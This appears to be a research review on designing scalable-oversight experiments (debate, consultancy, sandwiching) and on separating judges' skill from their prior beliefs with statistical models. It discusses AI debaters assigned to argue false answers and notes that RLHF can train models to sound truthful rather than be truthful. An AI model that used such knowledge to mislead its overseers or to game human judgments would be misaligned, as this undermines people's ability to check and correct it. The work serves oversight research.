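# Choosing task domains that separate oversight skill from judges' prior beliefs

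## Oversight experiments and what makes a good test question

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers test these methods by giving an AI's answer or argument to a human or AI judge and asking whether it is right. They usually measure success by the share of correct verdicts, but the meaning of that share depends a good deal on the subject of the questions.

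Suppose two judges each read a one-page argument from the same AI system, and the two arguments are equally clear and well sourced. One is about an obscure legal rule on when a notice to end a lease takes effect, and the other is about whether a gun-control law reduced shootings. Both judges answer correctly. The first had no opinion about lease notices and no stake in the answer, so the verdict came from reading the argument or from luck. The second may have long held a firm view on gun control and could have given the same verdict without reading the page. If the opposite answer had been correct, this judge might have rejected a sound argument and scored zero, without being any worse at reading arguments.

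### How the experiments work

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the situation to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Better training algorithms still depend on human judgments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue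 that a system trained by debate is safe, and one of its assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

Debate is the most studied proposal. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objection to its end, without having to think of the passport problem independently. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

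The same paper formalizes the idea by replacing the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays fast as questions grow). Alone, *H* can settle problems in the class P. If an AI supplies a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, *H* can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent may then answer with any objection *y*, the problem becomes whether some *x* survives every *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) for a question *q*. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who carries out *H* without error, so experiments are needed to test whether people come close enough to that.

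In the original proposal, both debaters may argue for the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one of them the false answer instead, because a debater inclined to be honest would give the judge no dishonesty to detect.

Consultancy is the standard comparison. One adviser argues for an assigned answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case of RLHF. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions and credits the open one to Roger. Its adviser chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions without a source article, so a judge who always agreed would have scored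 84% on them without checking anything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and a second criticises it. The matching consultancy removes the critic, and no model is told to defend a false answer.

Sandwiching is a way to test any of these methods. It was proposed in 2021 but remained untried until Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the answers only at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a group without medical training that tries, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, to make a language model give only sound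 medical advice. Their actual experiment used exam and reading-comprehension questions with known answers, so the answer key stood in for the experts.

### Nine criteria for a test question

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked which questions would make such experiments informative. They proposed that people play the debaters because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. AI systems now can, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides before human judges. Irving and Askell's criteria for choosing questions are still useful. They apply to what Irving and Askell call the task and later sections call the domain, which is the subject matter of the questions together with what information the judge does and does not get.

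*True answers are known.* Experimenters need to know the right answer independently of the debate to tell whether a judge found the truth or fell for a lie. This requirement is awkward because debate is ultimately meant for questions that nobody can otherwise answer. It is also hard to meet in practice. While writing the dishonest arguments for several promising physics puzzles, Barnes and colleagues noticed that the question was underspecified and a different answer was quite reasonable. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of their judges' errors in human debates at least partly to faulty questions.

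*False answers are plausible.* If the false answer is silly, or the judge already knows the right one, the honest debater wins whatever the judge's ability. Michael and colleagues used questions about little-known science fiction stories. For the false answer, they chose the wrong option that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor. In 91% of their debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

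*Debaters know more than the judge.* Without this gap, one could simply ask the judge. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, the gap was missing for one of the five participants, who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and better than the model. They excluded both people from the results. Experiments usually guarantee a gap through information asymmetry, where the debaters see a text or picture that the judge does not. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will also surpass people in reasoning and mathematics, which hiding a text does not simulate.

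*The full argument is longer than the debate.* If one side can write out a complete proof, the experiment only measures how well the judge checks proofs, and the opponent is unnecessary. Counting prime numbers, an example from the 2018 paper, is a suitable question. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for one of the halves is also false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a number with *n* binary digits, this takes about *n* steps, whereas checking every candidate would take 2ⁿ. Human experiments have to use rules to keep the debate shorter than the full argument. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 characters of quotation per turn from stories averaging 27,700 characters, and deducted a small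 amount from the judge's score for every extra round.

A good test question lets the judge check some of the facts, for example through a quotation that the software confirms as verbatim or a sentence from Wikipedia. If two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't, no argument can help the judge, because "heads" and "tails" are equally easy to assert.

*There are no tells.* A human liar may hesitate, look away or take longer to type. If judges choose the honest debater because of these cues, we learn nothing about AI from the result. Michael and colleagues therefore showed each pair of speeches only after both debaters had submitted theirs. AI models can have tells too, and when GPT-4 was the adviser in their consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the false answer (87%) than for the true one (74%). This was probably in part because training for honesty had made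 it bad at lying.

*Enough data is available.* Researchers want to compare many variants of a protocol, and each comparison uses up questions, debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 people over about seven months, and a ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Carro and colleagues let each person judge only once, so that one debate would not influence how they judged the next, and therefore needed 507 people for 507 verdicts.

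*The questions engage known biases.* Irving and Askell mark this criterion as optional, but without it an experiment cannot show whether judges set a prejudice aside once a debater points it out, or whether debate makes the prejudice worse.

*Ideally, the questions are realistic.* They would come from science, mathematics and ethics, where people will want to use AI. If a protocol works only on toy problems, its success may be due to features of those problems.

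### Where the criteria pull against each other

Irving and Askell summarized the first two criteria as "not too hard" and "not too easy". They doubted that one experiment could meet all nine criteria, and their two trial domains support that doubt.

In the single-pixel image debate, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on a blank field and the one pixel each may reveal, which is the only evidence that cannot be a lie. In the sample game, Red says the animal is a dog and marks a floppy ear. Blue says the same patch is a cat's pointed ear. Red replies that the head would then be where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks. Red marks a spot where the bricks would then have to leave an edge, and Blue resigns. One pixel is enough because if a player lies about a particular pixel,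 the opponent can reveal it. Without any extra work, the game provides known answers, plausible lies, better-informed debaters, an argument of unmanageable length, checkable facts and an endless supply of questions. But a judge can ruin it by giving each player fifteen seconds to name details of the picture, because only the honest player does this fluently. The game also doesn't involve any obvious bias or resemble anything people want AI to do. The honest player usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result.

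Debates between experts are realistic but introduce other problems. One debate asked whether P (the problems a computer can solve quickly) and BPP (those it can solve quickly with the help of random choices) are probably the same class. The layperson's part in the exchange was kept to a minimum to suppress tells. The layperson misunderstood the question, the honest debater couldn't see this to correct it, and the dishonest debater won. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, one judge asked questions throughout, and other judges then read the transcript. Every judge picked the honest debater. The questioning addressed the problem of misunderstanding, but it again made it possible for tells to reach the judge. The logic problem also had no proven answer at the time, so the ground truth was expert opinion. These two debates are anecdotes, useful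 mainly for showing how fixing one fault can introduce another. Experts are also scarce, and most have had little practice at lying well.

The hardest conflict is over whether to include bias in the test, and there are good reasons to do so. Irving and Askell think debate would help judges above some threshold of ability see past a prejudice, but would entrench the prejudice in judges below it. If they are right, success on questions about lease notices predicts little about success on gun control. The 2018 paper raises the same worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. It proposes choosing a domain where unaided answers are biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. One candidate domain is based on a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded either White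 or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it.

But when judges are biased about the test questions, their scores no longer measure oversight skill, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones by examining them. Judges do well when the truth fits their bias and badly when it doesn't, so their average score depends on how many questions of each kind the experimenter happened to include. Ground truth is also harder to establish, since subjects that divide people often have no agreed answer. So most designers keep bias out of their experiments. Michael and colleagues say that their judges began with no strong opinions and that results might differ on political or ethical questions. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument to AI research questions, where they expect less systematic bias, and exclude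 value judgements. These choices are sensible, but they leave the harder case of biased judges untested.

Irving and Askell's answer was to run many different experiments, which takes time and may miss how the criteria interact. Carro and colleagues found a partial solution. They chose scientific and technical topics that few people know, such as mirror life, asked the judges beforehand what they believed, and arranged for about half to start out wrong. Such mistaken beliefs make judging harder, but hardly anyone's politics depend on them. An experiment can therefore include prior belief (the answer a judge leans towards before any AI help) without including a favoured side (the answer a judge's outlook makes attractive).

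### Judging ability and knowledge

Irving and Askell distinguish the ability to judge arguments from knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows no law may be good at noticing that an argument contradicts itself or leaves an objection unanswered, and a subject expert may be poor at it. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. The distinction matters for their open question of whether judging ability in one domain carries over to another. Expertise often doesn't carry over, but they thought skill at evaluating arguments might. They also thought it must if people are to trust debate, since the method is meant for questions where no one can check the verdict afterwards.

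Oversight skill is harder to separate from background knowledge in practice. Michael and colleagues' two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, which suggests real differences in skill, but only within a single domain. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI coding agents, those who rated themselves more proficient in Python oversaw the agents more effectively, while experience with such agents made no detectable difference to whether they resolved defects. Python proficiency is background knowledge, but people also use it to examine code. A domain that requires no background would separate skill from knowledge, but it would be less realistic.

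Irving and Askell drew encouragement from research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed ahead for years, whereas an advantage due to luck would have faded. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results one to two years later, and putting superforecasters into teams improved theirs further. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They noted that much of the work in the forecasting research went into assembling a large stock of good questions, and they expected measuring judges to be no easier.

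Three things can contaminate such a measurement. The judge may already know the answer, or enough of it to make the argument unnecessary. The judge may also favour one side, which can make a good reader judge gun control badly without affecting the same person's verdict on lease notices. Finally, the judge may trust the AI, in the extreme case deferring to it by accepting an answer because the AI gave it. These can also combine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that some of Bowman and colleagues' participants answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the others. That strategy can outperform both the person and the model working alone, even if nobody weighs an argument.

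## Telling a judge's skill from a judge's beliefs in the scores

A judge can get 69% of verdicts correct either by reading arguments well or by backing the same side every time. A simple model shows which sets of claims distinguish these two kinds of judge and what to compute from their verdicts.

### A model of a single verdict

Suppose a judge reads an AI's argument about a claim and then calls the claim true or false. The odds of "true" are the probability of that answer divided by the probability of "false". The model gives the logarithm of these odds:

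log-odds of "true" = *b* + *s*·*T* + *k*·*C*

*T* is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. *C* is +1 if the claim supports the judge's favoured side and −1 if it goes against it. *s* is the judge's skill, *k* is how strongly the judge's beliefs influence the answer, and *b* is a general tendency to answer "true". Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 0.8 to 69% and 1.5 to 82%. A large *k* may come from wanting one side to be right or from an honest prior belief, and the model does not distinguish between them.

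With *b* set to 0 for now, skill and belief both favour the correct verdict when the favoured side is right about a claim, so the log-odds of a correct verdict are *s* + *k*. When the favoured side is wrong, they are *s* − *k*. Judge 1 has no skill and a strong belief, and is correct on 82% of claims where the favoured side is right and 18% where it is wrong. If the favoured side is right on 80% of the claims, this judge scores 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 69%. Judge 2 has some skill and no belief, and scores 69% on any set of claims.

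| | Skill *s* | Belief *k* | Score when the favoured side is right on 80% of claims | Score when it is right on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 69% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Judge 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 79% | 62% |

On a balanced set, where the favoured side is right half the time, belief alone does no better than chance, so Judge 1 drops to 50%. But balance doesn't make the scores of skilled judges comparable. Judge 3 is as skilled as Judge 2 but scores seven points lower, getting 91% of the claims right when the favoured side is right and 33% when it is wrong. Compared with Judge 2's 69%, belief raises accuracy by 22 points on one half of the claims and lowers it by 36 on the other. The gain is smaller than the loss because there is less room to improve near 100%. So if one group of judges scores below another on a balanced set, the groups may differ only in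 how strongly they hold their views.

The solution is to keep the two halves separate and convert each percentage back to log-odds. For Judge 3, 91% becomes 2.3 and 33% becomes −0.7. Their average is 0.8, which is *s*, and half their difference is 1.5, which is *k*. If *b* may differ from 0, the experimenter needs four percentages, for true and false claims on each side. Only three are needed to fit the model, so the experimenter can use the fourth to test whether skill itself changes with the side, for instance because judges look harder for flaws in unwelcome claims.

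This calculation only works if the favoured side is wrong about some claims. If that side is right about every claim, *T* and *C* are always equal and the formula becomes *b* + (*s* + *k*)·*T*. A judge with *s* = 0.8 and *k* = 0 then behaves exactly like one with *s* = 0 and *k* = 0.8, and no statistical method can tell them apart.

The general lean *b* is common in practice. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) examined 539 classroom poll questions and found that true/false questions were much easier for students when the right answer was "true", which fits a habit of agreeing. Debates between two opposing answers mostly avoid this, since the judge cannot call both true, but they do not address *k*.

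The model is also limited as a measure of oversight skill because *s* includes anything that helps a judge tell true from false, even what the judge already knew. Oversight skill is closer to how much *s* rises when the judge sees the AI's argument.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists make a similar split with signal detection theory. In this theory, each claim strikes the judge as more or less convincing. True claims are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the judge has to draw a line somewhere and call everything above it true. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false one, in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance of the judge's line from the midpoint between them. Both come from the hit rate *H* (the share of true claims called true) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share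 of false claims called true):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Judge 2 has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a *d*′ of 0.99 and a *c* of 0.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who check AI outputs for errors. They count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that this requires an experimenter to choose a standard of fairness first.

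Judges can become less accurate because they reject more, without getting worse at telling good answers from bad ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and the reviews that exposed the fault were always visible. As the recommending assistant gave a more elaborate account of how carefully it had checked, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations, but they rejected 60% of the good ones, up from 39%. Their sensitivity (*d*′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while their threshold (*c*) moved from −0.94 to −1.58, which in this study means towards rejection. The judges had become more suspicious, and a more capable judge would be the wrong remedy for that. However, because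 they caught almost every error in all conditions, the experiment is better evidence that their threshold moved than that their sensitivity held steady.

Rates of 0% or 100% need correcting because *z* is infinite at those values. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of people checking AI-assisted work, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. Five hits out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With few claims per judge, the correction largely determines the result. A judge who makes no mistakes gets a *d*′ of 2.8 on five true and five false claims, and 4.0 on twenty of each.

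Computing *d*′ does not remove the effect of belief either, if the experimenter pools all the claims. Judge 3's pooled *d*′ on the balanced set is 0.61, well below Judge 2's 0.99. Computed separately for welcome and unwelcome claims, it is 0.90 both times, and *c* is −0.88 for welcome claims and +0.88 for unwelcome ones. (The remaining gap between 0.90 and 0.99 arises because the model uses a logistic curve and *d*′ a normal one.)

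*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measured the counterparts of *s*, *b* and *k* in people judging without AI. In one study, 274 Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, 20 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. In the other, 222 people for or against COVID-19 vaccines judged 80 statements about them, divided the same way. The effect of belief was measured as the difference in *c* between unwelcome and welcome claims. In the normal-curve version of the model, this difference equals 2*k* and *d*′ equals 2*s*, so the two are on the same scale. The average *d*′ was 0.52 and the average belief effect 0.66 for political headlines, compared with 1.21 and 0.90 for vaccine statements. Belief therefore had a larger effect than skill on judgments of the headlines but a smaller one on judgments of the vaccine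 statements, although the samples also differed, since the vaccine study recruited mostly in Britain.

The three quantities look like separate traits. Hubeny and colleagues computed them from half of the claims and used them to predict which falsehoods people would accept in the other half. Each quantity independently improved the predictions in both studies, with one exception among the vaccine tests. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking also had a higher *d*′. But none of the 15 personality and thinking-style measures reliably predicted the belief effect. Only the need to belong correlated with it in both studies, and that weak correlation lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for party or vaccine attitude. These questionnaires therefore can't replace measuring *k* on the claims themselves.

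A shifted line is not always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for someone who wants the best expected result when looking for errors. The checker should flag a statement if the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from an error as from a true statement:

β* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(*V*<sub>CR</sub> + *C*<sub>FA</sub>) / (*V*<sub>H</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>)]

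*V*<sub>CR</sub> and *V*<sub>H</sub> are the values of passing a true statement and catching an error, and *C*<sub>FA</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If these four quantities are equal and 84% of the statements are true, β* is 5.25, and a sensible checker passes statements that seem only mildly suspicious.

Debate experiments usually collect one verdict per debate, which leaves little data for estimating any judge's *d*′. Andreea Zaman's *Can We Trust the Judge?* proposes treating each subclaim as a separate trial. The judge would rate how true each subclaim is and how confident they are in that rating before choosing a winner. The ratings would yield both *d*′ and meta-*d*′, which measures how well the judge's confidence tracks their accuracy, in the same units as *d*′. Zaman treats a ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ of about 0.8 as good and one below 0.5 as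 poor.

Measuring confidence separately seems worthwhile. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found that Democrats were more discerning but were no better at knowing when they were right. Among Chen and colleagues' AI judges, the one that rejected the most good recommendations reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected one and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so nobody could have used its confidence to catch those mistakes.

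Zaman gives no data for the proposal, and it has some difficulties. The experimenter needs a known answer for every subclaim, not just for the question. Ratings within one debate also depend on each other, so ten subclaim ratings provide less evidence than ten separate verdicts. And a dishonest debater can build a false case from true statements by leaving out relevant facts. A judge could rate every statement correctly and still pick the wrong winner, so subclaim scores can add to the final verdict but not replace it.

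### Where the usual measures mislead

Raw accuracy mixes *s*, *k* and *b* in proportions that depend on the choice of claims, as the table shows. Scoring the debaters instead of the judge has the same problem. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) introduces the agent score difference, a measure of how far a mechanism favours truth-telling over deception. If the favoured side is right on 80% of the claims, even Judge 1, who understands neither agent, will reward the truthful one more often than the deceptive one.

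*Gain over a no-help baseline.* Many experimenters subtract judges' scores on their own from their scores with help. Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy with judges who answered directly. This accounts for what judges already knew, but it fails when they start below 50%. Suppose a judge has *s* = 0 and *k* = 1.5, and the side they favour is wrong on 80% of the claims. Alone, this judge scores 31%. If a debate is so confusing that the judge gives up and guesses at random, the score rises to 50%, an apparent gain of 19 points. If the favoured side is instead right on 80% of the claims, the same confusion lowers the score from 69% to 50%. The judge learns nothing in either case, and *s* stays at 0.

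If a judge with baseline accuracy *A* replaces a share *g* of the verdicts with coin tosses, the expected gain in accuracy is *g*(½ − *A*), which is positive whenever *A* is below one half. Any protocol that merely makes judges less sure of themselves will therefore seem to help judges who began with mistaken beliefs.

Percentage-point gains are also hard to compare between groups that start at different levels. Suppose a debate adds 0.8 to everyone's log-odds of being right. Someone who starts at 50% gains 19 points, someone at 10% gains 10, and someone at 90% gains 5.

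These problems affect how to read *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims. If the sceptics had started at 20% accuracy, tossing a coin on about one claim in six could have produced their gain. Judges who start above 50% can't improve by tossing coins, but they can improve by relying more on their prior beliefs, if those are usually right. In the same study, debate did 4 to 10 percentage points better than consultancy, which is a fairer comparison because prior beliefs affect both protocols. Even so, one protocol may simply unsettle judges' beliefs more than the other.

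*Before-and-after change.* Asking the same judge before and after a debate avoids differences between people, but the results can mislead if the analyst looks only at judges who began wrong. On a true/false question, those judges can only stay wrong or improve. Suppose all judges answer by tossing a coin both times. Half of those who were wrong the first time are right the second time, so this group's accuracy rises from 0% to 50%. Accuracy in the group that began right falls from 100% to 50%, and overall accuracy does not change. Any report of improvement among judges who began wrong therefore needs to include the matching figure for those who began right.

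Some analysts report both the share of wrong answers that judges correct (the helpful switch rate) and the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones (the harmful switch rate). The two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If a judge starts with 90 right answers out of 100, a helpful switch rate of 50% corrects five answers, while a harmful switch rate of 10% spoils nine.

Switch rates also make deference look like excellent judgement. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, the adviser was right 84% of the time. If a judge always followed such advice without checking it, and the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to the judge's, 84% of the judge's wrong answers would become right and only 16% of the right ones would become wrong.

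It's more informative to look only at cases where judge and adviser disagree, and compare how often the judge gives way when the adviser is right and when the adviser is wrong. For the judge who always follows the adviser, both rates are 100% and *d*′ is 0. Some deference is reasonable, however. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a useful automated aid should set a lower threshold for calling something a signal when the aid has flagged it than when it hasn't. A judge may therefore switch based on a sensible estimate of the adviser's reliability, without examining the argument.

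The kind of error matters as well. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of AI judges on code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 macro-F1 points for three pairings of models and made almost no difference for two others. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, which is valuable in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model bad reasoning. But if the judges had been accepting too many answers, a general shift towards rejection could have produced some of that improvement without any rise in *s*.

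*Mixed-effects regression* estimates the model's terms from all the verdicts together and lets each judge and each claim deviate from the average. The claim deviations are easy to forget, but they matter because a thousand people judging the same ten claims provide good evidence about those ten and little about others in the domain.

*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (Perez Santangelo and Solovey, 2023) applied it to 1,353 Argentine voters, who judged 15 true and 15 false statements by politicians. In the paper's model, the probability of answering "true" is Φ(*d*′·*isTRUE* − *c*), where *isTRUE* is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Both *d*′ and *c* could vary with the person, the statement, and how well the statement fitted the person's politics. A separate group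 of 1,210 people had rated that fit, which gave a graded version of *C*. One standard deviation more political agreement raised belief by 0.66, whether or not the statement was true, and changed *d*′ by only about 0.08. The model also needs no correction for judges with perfect scores.

The regression is the best of these measures, but it depends on the analyst including *C* and measuring it well. If the analyst leaves it out, Judge 3's skill on a balanced set comes out as about 0.5 instead of 0.8. Party preference is a rough guide to a person's view of a particular claim. Someone who votes for the right but disagrees with it about pensions has the wrong *C* for every pension claim, and such mistakes make *k* look smaller than it is. Regression also can't separate skill from beliefs when the favoured side is nearly always right, because *T* and *C* then carry almost the same information.

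### Checking whether a question works the same way in two groups

All these measures assume that the questions are sound. Designers of educational tests check individual questions with item response theory, which gives each question a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the person's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty (the ability at which the chance is 50%) and *a* is its discrimination, or how steeply the curve rises there. A question with *a* near 0 gives no information about ability, however many people answer it.

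Kahan, in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, plotted people's chance of answering a question correctly against their science comprehension, which he measured with an 18-question scale given to 2,000 Americans. A person of average comprehension had about a 70% chance of knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms, and a 20% chance of knowing that nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere. Both chances rose with comprehension. The curve for a true/false question on whether humans developed from earlier species of animals was almost flat, staying close to 50% for people well below and well above average.

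The flat line combined two groups with different results. Among people of average comprehension, about 80% of the relatively non-religious answered the evolution question correctly, against about 30% of the relatively religious. On the other questions, the two groups had the same curves. This is called differential item functioning. Under a definition that *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces to Scheuneman in 1979, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. A difference in average ability between groups, such as the slight one between Kahan's, does not by itself make a question biased.

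The model predicts that when two groups favour opposite sides of a claim, their log-odds differ by 2*k* at every level of skill. The gap between 80% and 30% corresponds to a *k* of about 1.1. Test designers call a constant gap uniform. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030 and R* describes two ways to deal with it: treat the question as a separate one for each group, or combine it with others and see whether the gaps cancel. If the gap changes with ability, it is non-uniform and the question has to be removed. Kahan's evolution question has a non-uniform gap. Religious people with high comprehension were, if anything, slightly less likely to answer it correctly than those with low comprehension, so a single fixed *k* does not describe them well.

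An oversight researcher could run the same check by fitting a logistic regression for each claim. The regression would predict whether a verdict is correct from the judge's skill, the judge's group and the product of the two. An effect of group indicates a uniform gap, and an effect of the product indicates a non-uniform one.

It is hard to find a measure of skill for this regression. Test designers often use the total test score, but *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* warns that matching people on a biased score makes the results misleading. If most claims in an oversight experiment favour one party, that party's supporters get higher totals than their skill warrants. Matching on the total then pairs them with more skilled supporters of the other party, and a fair claim can look biased against them. Scores on neutral material, such as the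 rules on lease notices, would be a safer basis for matching, provided that skill on that material carries over to the claims in the experiment.

A gap between groups also doesn't show what caused it. One group may know more about the subject, or the groups may differ in *b*. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that people who tend to answer "different person" when unsure do better on pairs of photographs that show different people. Question difficulty can't be validly compared between groups that differ in this tendency. Similarly, a distrustful group of judges will find false claims easy and true ones hard, whatever the claims are about.

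Kahan tested one explanation by adding the words "According to the theory of evolution" to the start of the question. The gap between religious and non-religious people disappeared, which suggests that the original wording had measured identity rather than ignorance of the science. But the new question was so easy that it could only identify people with very low comprehension. The added words also changed the task to reporting what the theory holds. Oversight experiments can seldom use this fix, because the judge has to decide whether a claim is true, and someone can correctly report what a theory or an agency holds without deciding that.

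## What judges already know, and how much they trust the AI

Judges can do well on a test without examining the AI's output, either by already knowing the answers or, if they know nothing, by agreeing with an AI that is usually right. The first sandwiching experiment did not rule out either possibility.

Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant and two sets of four-option questions. The first set came from MMLU, a benchmark made up largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The second came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant passages.

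| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model beat the model's best solo result by about ten points on both tests. This was encouraging in 2022 because the participants worked out for themselves how to get good answers from an unreliable system. Their notes describe sensible methods. On the exam questions, they asked for individual facts before asking for the answer, or asked about each option in a separate true/false question, clearing the conversation each time. They came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then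 searched the text for it.

On the exam questions, however, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, somewhat more than their accuracy justified. When the four participants' combined vote had 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time. The experimenters also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn when to trust the assistant, which is impossible when the answers are unknown. Bowman and colleagues list this feedback among their reasons for not relying on the method with more capable systems. They also cite the removal of the two strongest participants and the use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions, a format that was probably in the model's training data.

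### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with more wrong answers on the exam questions. If questioning the model had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped, or at least done no harm. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and each extra message went with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and Recchia and colleagues found a wider gap there, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. Conversation length made no detectable difference on the stories.

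This led them to suspect that participants were answering the exam questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. An example shows how much that strategy can raise a score. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 57. About 14 of the guesses will be right, so the person scores 57%, the same as Bowman's participants. If the person instead defers on those 57 questions to a model that also scores 57%, the model gets 32 or 33 of them right, for a total of 75 or 76. Bowman's participants scored 75% with the model. In the example, the combined score is 18 or 19 points higher than either would get alone, although neither has checked the other's answers.

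The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, five points below people's actual 77%. Something else must have helped, and finding and checking quotations is a good candidate. A person who hasn't had time to read a story can also answer few questions from memory, which fits the lack of any pattern in the story transcripts.

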